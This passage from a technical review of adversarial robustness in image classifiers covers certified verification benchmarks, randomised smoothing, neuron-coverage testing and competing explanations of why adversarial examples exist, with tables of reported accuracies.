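| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| | Interval bounds only | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
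| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| | Interval bounds only | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, wide network | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| | Interval bounds only | 26.77% | 19.82% |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the newer methods gained about ten points of certified accuracy over interval bounds alone. At 8/255, AD-CERT gained barely half a point, although it improved clean accuracy by five points. De Palma suspects that networks built from ordinary hidden units may have fundamental limits at the larger budget.

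SortNet avoids the problem through its design. It is 1-Lipschitz, which here means that no logit can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. At 8/255, the correct logit can fall by at most 8/255 and a wrong one can rise by at most 8/255, so a lead of more than 16/255 proves that the prediction can't change, and the tester doesn't need branch-and-bound. But SortNet does much worse than MTL-IBP at 2/255, with 56.94% certified accuracy, so no design is best at every budget.

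The best certified accuracy at 8/255 is about 33 points below the best accuracy under attack on the leaderboard. Much of this difference comes from network size and the amount of training data, not from the stricter test. With adversarial training, the small seven-layer CNN reaches only about 42% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 73.7% for the record network.

Making a network larger can also make it harder to certify. The CNNs trained for verification in VNN-COMP came from a set of six. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the problem, had first tested each of the six on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, widening the network raised clean accuracy from 83.54% to 85.37% but lowered certified accuracy from 66.04% to 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of images, up from 6.58%. Robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 72.6% for the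 narrower network and 74.6% for the wider one, so the test doesn't show which is more robust. The timeouts on the wider network alone took almost 17 days of computing.

Scale is a bigger obstacle on ImageNet. With the images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and a perturbation budget of only 1/255, De Palma's method averaged 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides guarantees for networks too large for these verifiers, but it changes the classifier and allows a small chance of error. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a smoothed classifier $g$ from any classifier $f$. To label an image, $g$ makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs $f$ on the noisy copies and returns the most common label.

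Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label among the noisy copies and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

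With two classes, this becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, the formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For the smoothed classifier it is a guaranteed minimum, because Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing any classifier with the same $p_A$ gives a result at least as robust as smoothing one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack.

The guarantee covers $g$, not the original network $f$, which may still fail on tiny changes. It also depends on probabilities that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so the tester has to estimate them from samples and accept a small risk of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23 at $\sigma = 0.5$. If 100,000 copies agree, the limit rises to 1.91, an increase of about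 55% for a hundred times more computation.

In 2019, smoothing was the only method that had certified classifiers on full-size ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues reported these accuracies for the best noise level at each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

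More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the picture, so clean accuracy falls. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that improved on these figures, for instance by adding adversarial training to the smoothing.

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 distance, which is a weak guarantee against the ℓ∞ attacks used in most tests. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, changing every value by 4/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. A certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers only ℓ∞ changes of up to a third of one pixel step. Researchers have developed other kinds of noise for regions of other shapes, but the same overview mentions a series of negative results on smoothing.

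### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how many lines of a program their tests have run, since the tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never ran. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any picture runs the same code. The network's behaviour depends on its weights and on which hidden units respond.

Kexin Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of hidden units, or neurons, that at least one test image activates above a threshold $t$:

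$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n : f(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\big|}{N},$$

where $T$ is the set of test images, $f(n, x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on image $x$, and $N$ is the number of neurons. If one picture activates neurons 1 and 2 of a four-neuron network and another activates neurons 2 and 3, coverage is 75%. All 10,000 MNIST test digits together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three networks that Pei and colleagues tested.

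DeepXplore is also the name of their program, which searches for errors and coverage together. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an image to which they all give the same label $c$. It then picks one network, $j$, and changes the image by gradient ascent to increase

$$\sum_{k \ne j} p_k(x)_c \;-\; \lambda_1\, p_j(x)_c \;+\; \lambda_2\, f(n, x).$$

Here $p_k(x)_c$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to label $c$. The first two terms favor inputs on which network $j$ disagrees with the others, and the last favors inputs that activate a neuron $n$ that no earlier test has activated. The user can restrict the changes, for example to lighting.

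When the networks disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong, so the tester can find errors without labelling the new images. But the program misses any mistake that all the networks share, and adversarial examples often transfer between networks. The search is much like a white-box attack, except that it uses the other networks' predictions in place of the correct label.

### Finer criteria and concolic testing

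A neuron can pass the threshold in many different ways, so a later framework called DeepGauge divides its behaviour more finely. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the definitions:

- *k*-multisection coverage records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training images and cuts that range into *k* equal sections. It counts the share of sections that the tests reach. If the range is 0 to 2 and *k* is 10, outputs of 0.1, 0.15 and 1.3 cover two sections, or 20%.
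- Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range, such as 2.4 or −0.3 in this example. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it.
- Top-*k* coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test image.

Other criteria cover pairs of neurons. Sign-sign coverage, described in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), requires tests in which a change in one neuron's sign independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. It adapts modified condition/decision coverage, a software criterion that requires each condition in a program to affect a decision on its own. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) provide a tool that measures all these kinds of coverage and apply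 it to networks including LeNet-5 and ResNet20.

Concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", can generate images to meet such criteria. The program runs the network on a real image and records the conditions that led to the result. A solver then searches for a new image that reverses one of those conditions. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports its use with neuron coverage and other criteria. For example, the hidden unit added to the three-pixel classifier is active when $a + b$ exceeds 0.9. Starting from an image with $a = b = 0.4$, the solver could activate the unit by raising both pixels to just above 0.45.

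A verifier splits the same problem at the same point, but it bounds the score for every image on each side, whereas a coverage test needs only one image. The image (0.6, 0.5, 0.6) activates the hidden unit and scores 0.2, so the classifier gives it the same label as the original. This one test achieves 100% neuron coverage without revealing an error. Yet (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), which is within 0.1 of the original image, scores −0.05 and gets the wrong label.

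### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The evidence suggests that high neuron coverage doesn't reliably rule out failures. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs were enough for almost 100% neuron coverage, and reports that unusual failures remained after coverage was complete. The coverage figure seems to contradict the DeepXplore study, in which 10,000 digits achieved much lower coverage. Differences between the networks may explain some of the gap, but the score also depends on the threshold $t$, so a tester can raise coverage by lowering $t$ without adding tests.

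Zenan Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that structural coverage can mislead because adversarial examples exist throughout the small regions into which these criteria divide a network's behaviour, while natural images reach few of those regions. The errors that coverage-guided tools find may therefore come from their built-in adversarial search. The effects of adversarial search and coverage guidance are hard to separate in DeepXplore, because the same gradient steps look for both disagreement between networks and higher coverage. DeepXplore also judged the coverage term partly by the diversity of the resulting images, measured as ℓ1 distance from the starting picture, but more varied images do not necessarily contain more kinds of error.

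In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues extended existing attacks with a term that encourages neuron coverage and compared the resulting sets of images. Sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural images and produced predictions more concentrated on particular labels, so aiming for coverage would have made the tests worse. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that coverage is also only weakly linked to robustness.

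Supporters of coverage testing have mostly responded with new criteria. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* concludes that neuron coverage is too coarse and calls for a criterion that accounts for how each layer depends on the one before. Surprise adequacy measures how much a test image differs from the training images, instead of counting activated neurons. One version estimates how likely the image would be given the training data, so that testers can look for unlikely images. This could help them choose which new photographs to label, but surprise is a doubtful sign of an attack because an attacker could aim for an unsurprising image, much as Tramèr and colleagues evaded a detector by imitating the logits of a genuine picture.

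*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) continues the work on structural criteria. It still starts from the comparison with program branches, and argues that coverage should use neuron activity to determine whether inputs have passed through all possible cases. It distinguishes coverage of a neuron's main working range from coverage of its extremes, and adds a measure for whole layers. Counting cases remains difficult under these measures. A network with 1,000 hidden units has 1,000 units to check under neuron coverage, but up to $2^{1000}$ combinations of active and inactive units, and each combination can contain both correctly classified images and adversarial ones.

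## What do the failures show about what the networks have learned?

Ordinary networks rely partly on faint patterns that predict the label but people don't notice, and an attacker can reverse those patterns with very small changes to an image. This explanation has the most experimental support, though it does not cover every adversarial example. An older explanation is that the failures come from the way a network adds up thousands of inputs. Adversarial training reduces the reliance on faint patterns, but the resulting networks still don't classify images as people do.

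### Nearly linear, with thousands of inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear score. With $n$ values and an average weight size of $m$, a sign step of $\varepsilon$ moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with an average weight size of 0.01, a step of 8/255 moves the score by about 0.96. Random changes mostly cancel out. Fawzi (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that for linear classifiers, the advantage of deliberate changes over random noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

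Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost linearly because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Their evidence was that a single gradient step caused so many errors. On MNIST, a step of 0.25 produced an error rate of 99.9% in a linear classifier with ten outputs and 89.4% in a neural network. A step of 0.1 made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of rescaled CIFAR-10 images, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels.

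Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected in 2016 that the score of the unaltered image can also grow with the number of inputs. Suppose someone doubles the height and width of a CIFAR-10 image by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, and the classifier keeps the same weight for every copy. The attack can now move the weighted sum by 3.9 instead of 0.96, but the original sum is also four times as large, so the classifier is no easier to fool with the larger image.

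Measurements on trained networks seem to support the objection. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that in networks with random weights, the smallest harmful ℓ∞ change shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, while the ℓ2 distance stays about the same. Networks can therefore be vulnerable without any training. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures, so by that rule the typical change per value should be seven times smaller. But on trained ResNets, HopSkipJump found almost the same distance per value for both datasets. The comparison is rough because the networks and pictures differ.

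A linear classifier with many inputs isn't necessarily fragile either. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made CIFAR-sized images that were all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9 on this task. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image when each pixel could change by at most 0.01. The same network was still robust after one pass through the training data. It became fragile by bending its boundary around the mislabelled images, so its fragility didn't come from being too linear.

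Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, provide indirect evidence about the linear explanation, which they weren't testing. They varied how sharply the hidden units curve in adversarially trained CNNs, and robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The linear explanation would suggest the drop in accuracy below that range. The drop above it is hard to interpret, because a higher maximum doesn't mean a less linear unit overall. For example, one of their functions is $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+e^{\alpha x})$, and raising $\alpha$ sharpens its bend at zero while straightening it everywhere else. They also trained only one network per setting.

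Near-linearity helps explain why a single gradient step is often enough to change a network's classification, but not why training gives so much weight to directions that an attacker can exploit.

### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that those directions come from the data. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, and a network has no reason to prefer ears and tails to a faint texture that works equally well. In their terms, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful but non-robust if

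$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0,$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the changes within the budget. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 on cats and −0.1 on dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.3. It helps to classify ordinary pictures, but under attack its average on cats falls to −0.2, which points to "dog".

Their main experiment tested whether such features are real properties of the images:

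1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule such as taking the next class in the list.
3. They used a small targeted attack to make the network assign the picture to that class. The ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.5.
4. They labelled the altered picture with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". To a person, the training set now looked mislabelled.
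5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

If the attacks had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful about real cats. The table shows the second network's accuracy alongside a replication from *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026). Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

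| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, replication | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is more convincing because the visible content there consistently points to a wrong label, so a network that had learned only visible patterns would score close to zero.

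*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured a flaw in the random-label result. Random labels start out unrelated to the visible content, so even a slight nudge towards the target class creates a weak visible clue. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that small attacks can't reverse. It reached 23.5% accuracy from the random-label pictures but only 6.8% from the shifted-label pictures, which is worse than guessing, so he found no such leak in the second set. He compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure, since the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.

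Eric Wallace suggested that the second network might just be copying the first through its labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be recovering the first one's weights. They accept that it could still be copying the first network's features, but copied features would improve accuracy on new pictures only if they were already useful.

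The same idea explains why attacks transfer. Networks that pick up the same faint patterns seem to fail when an attacker reverses them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those pictures.

### Adversarial examples without useful patterns

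Nakkiran showed that this account is incomplete by constructing adversarial examples that teach a new network almost nothing. His attack minimises

$$L\big(f(x'), t\big) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L\big(f_i(x'), y\big),$$

so it pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the target $t$ while keeping ten other networks $f_i$ on the correct label $y$. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

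| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after training, correct labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on his images learned the visible content and attached the wrong labels to it, as a person would. In this version, visible patterns had more influence than faint ones even with ordinary PGD. When he used ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5 instead, accuracy was 33.2% on the correct labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. The dominant patterns therefore depend on the attack used to make the training images.

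Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, removing every other defect from a network will still leave it vulnerable. They also saw Nakkiran's examples as further support for their account of transfer, because the examples don't fool other networks and networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images. That seems right, but the formal definition of a non-robust feature is still a weak point. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, because for any robust feature someone can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition doesn't fully capture the intuitive idea.

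Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. They trained four more copies of the attacked ResNet-50 from different starting weights and scored each attack by how much it changed the copies' average output. A score of 1 means the output changed as much as it would between real pictures of the two classes, and a score near 0 means it hardly changed. They call low-scoring cases adversarial bugs. The last column gives the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.1.

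| CIFAR-10 network | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy after targeted PGD | Score below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the standard budget, nearly all successful PGD attacks on the ordinary network also changed the output of its copies. The attack needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.013 (about 3/255) to shift the features shared by ordinary networks and 0.051 (13/255) to shift those shared by adversarially trained networks. The interpretation depends on the assumption that patterns shared by the copies come from the data, but four networks with the same design and training set could also share a quirk unrelated to useful features.

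Bugs seem brittle. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95% of the time, but examples made with Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label 86% of the time. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss, reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. Accuracy under attack was still only 7.5%, because the shared features were as easy to manipulate as before.

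### Can the data alone make a network robust?

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the faint patterns from the training set. They started from an unrelated picture and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to a chosen training picture. They then gave the altered picture the chosen picture's label. A network trained on the resulting set was somewhat robust, even though its architecture and ordinary training method were unchanged.

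In the replication, this robustness was limited. Against perturbations of 3/255, the network kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary network and 83.2% for the adversarially trained one. At 8/255, it kept only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Ang Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that robust features alone are therefore not enough. Crawford and colleagues instead found that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, which it could apparently assemble from the cleaned pictures. The choice of training pictures clearly matters, but it doesn't determine which patterns a network will extract from them.

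Ang Li and colleagues also made a broader objection. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), they argued that non-robust features help only networks trained to predict labels, so they are shortcuts for one kind of task. This would limit the claim that the features are generally useful, but it wouldn't contradict the experiments above, which all used labels.

### Newer tests

*Natural Jammers* examines whether non-robust features harm the classification of unaltered photographs. It identifies test images that robust networks classify better than ordinary networks do, and presents evidence that non-robust features mislead the ordinary networks on those images. Such images prove little by themselves, since any two networks make some different mistakes, so the argument depends on the paper's causal tests.

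*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the mislabelled-picture experiment on five medical image datasets from MedMNIST. Medical images are a useful extension because a faint pattern in them could be a real sign of disease or an artifact of the scanner, and a network could score well on test images from the same source by using either.

Another line of research concerns how a network stores its features. In superposition, a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), Gorton and Lewis found in 2025 that adversarial examples exploit this overlap and that adversarial training reduces it. The 2026 paper proposes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, leaving fewer to pack into the layer. On artificial data, where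 the researchers knew which features were robust, training discarded exactly the non-robust ones. This is harder to check on real photographs, because researchers don't know in advance which features are robust.

In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained face classifiers to use non-robust features, then ran an attack that tries to reconstruct the faces of the people in the training set. A separate network recognised the right person in 84% of reconstructions from an ordinary ResNet-152, but in only 6.5% after this training. The classifiers remained more accurate than those with competing privacy defences, although they became easier to fool with adversarial examples. A network can evidently identify people well without containing much that an attacker could use to reconstruct a recognisable face.

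### Texture, borders and layers in CNNs

A CNN's first filters cover only small patches of an image, which may make texture easier to learn than overall shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2019 with cue-conflict images, such as a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that matched one of the two cues, about 96% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22% of an ordinary ResNet-50's. Training the network on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which makes local texture unreliable, raised its share to 81%.

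Correcting the texture bias has not been shown to stop strong attacks. Yingwei Li and colleagues trained networks on conflicting shape and texture cues in 2020 and reported a gain of 14.4 points for a ResNet-152 under FGSM, but resisting a single-step attack is weak evidence of resisting PGD. The link seems stronger in the other direction, since Tianyuan Zhang and Zhanxing Zhu found in 2019 that adversarially trained CNNs rely more on shape. This fits the earlier finding that such networks depend less on high frequencies. Even if a network relies mainly on shape in unaltered pictures, an attacker can still disturb the small edges it uses to identify the shape.

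Other weaknesses come from how a CNN handles image borders and resolution. Many CNNs add a border of zeros so that filters can cover the edge of the picture. *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* (Gavrikov, 2023) found that attacks often produce unusual patterns there. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2025) reports that enlarging the input or changing how the network shrinks its feature maps improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet designs.

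Identifying which layer is responsible for a failure is harder. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) builds on a method that treats a network's first layers as a feature extractor. For two pictures from different classes, the method finds the smallest changes that make the extractor's outputs identical. If those changes are within the perturbation budget, later layers cannot distinguish the altered pictures, so any classifier built on that extractor must misclassify at least one. Repeating this for many pairs gives an upper bound on the robust accuracy that any later layers could achieve.

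The method can overrate the robustness of layers in CNNs. A layer with 64 feature maps of 32 × 32 turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536, and different pictures usually still have different outputs. Under the original method, such a layer would count as perfectly robust even if it made the important differences extremely faint, because a later layer could in principle amplify them again. Wang and Cullina therefore multiply the layer's output by a random matrix that reduces it to fewer numbers before they measure distances. They report that this gives informative results about individual layers where the original method gives none. The results describe how good a layer's output is as a basis for a robust classifier, not how much the layer contributes to a particular attack.

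Engstrom and colleagues used a simpler measure. They divided the largest change an attack can cause in a layer's output by the average distance between the layer's outputs for two different pictures. By this measure, the first few layers of ordinary VGG and AlexNet networks were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The ordinary networks' final predictions were not, so much of the damage must build up in later layers.

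*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports that the intermediate layers of ResNet-152 networks on CIFAR-10 still mostly represented the original class after a successful attack. The attack had not targeted those layers, so the result does not show that they would work as a defence. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that used intermediate layers, failed under an attack designed for it.

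Most of the weakness isn't specific to convolution. Linear classifiers also fail under tiny changes, and faint patterns that fool one architecture can also fool others. Shikhar Tuli and colleagues found in 2021 that ordinary vision transformers tend to rely more on shape than CNNs do. Transformers are still vulnerable to attack, though, and the same adversarial training makes the two designs about equally robust under the ℓ∞ norm.

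### Does a robust network see as people do?

These changes can also mislead people. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues computed changes that fooled a group of ten CNNs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255. They showed people the altered pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals, and more than when the same pattern was added upside down, so the changes did more than degrade the image. When a picture showed neither class, people chose the class the attack targeted more often than chance. But the budget was four times the one normally used on CIFAR-10, and the experiment tested only brief glimpses.

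Reznik and colleagues took the opposite approach and looked for images on which robust networks disagree. They used the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks compared earlier, two CNNs and two transformers. For each pair, an evolutionary search adjusted the inputs to an image generator until one network gave a high probability to, say, "lion" and the other to "race car". The search needed no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't affect it. For each of the 1,008 resulting images, ten of the 60 participants chose between the two labels.

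| Network | Agreement with people, images made to target it |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6% |

A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images that all ten people labelled the same way, the networks chose that label only 45% to 55% of the time.

The way the images were selected explains part of this result. The two targeted networks always gave opposite answers, so whichever label a person chose, exactly one network matched. The average over the four networks therefore had to be 50%, however humanlike they were. But each network didn't have to be so close to 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network matched them about 86% of the time. The result shows that none of the four is much closer to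 people than the others, but it can't show how far all four are from people.

Images made by targeting other networks give a better estimate of how often networks agree with people. On those images, the same four networks did so 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust networks, none of them used to generate the images, averaged 67.3%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Two networks still classified each of these images differently, so agreement on ordinary photographs could be much higher.

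Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people more often. When Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account, the two CNNs matched people slightly better than the two transformers on images made with other networks, but the networks were also trained differently, so architecture may not explain the difference. The study included no ordinarily trained networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brought the robust ones closer to human judgement.

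There is other evidence that adversarial training can bring a network's judgements closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one, and studies in which images designed to control robust networks had corresponding effects on people. These results are compatible with the new one, because adversarial training only teaches a network to keep the same label close to each training picture. It doesn't directly train the network on images further away, where people may still agree on what they see.
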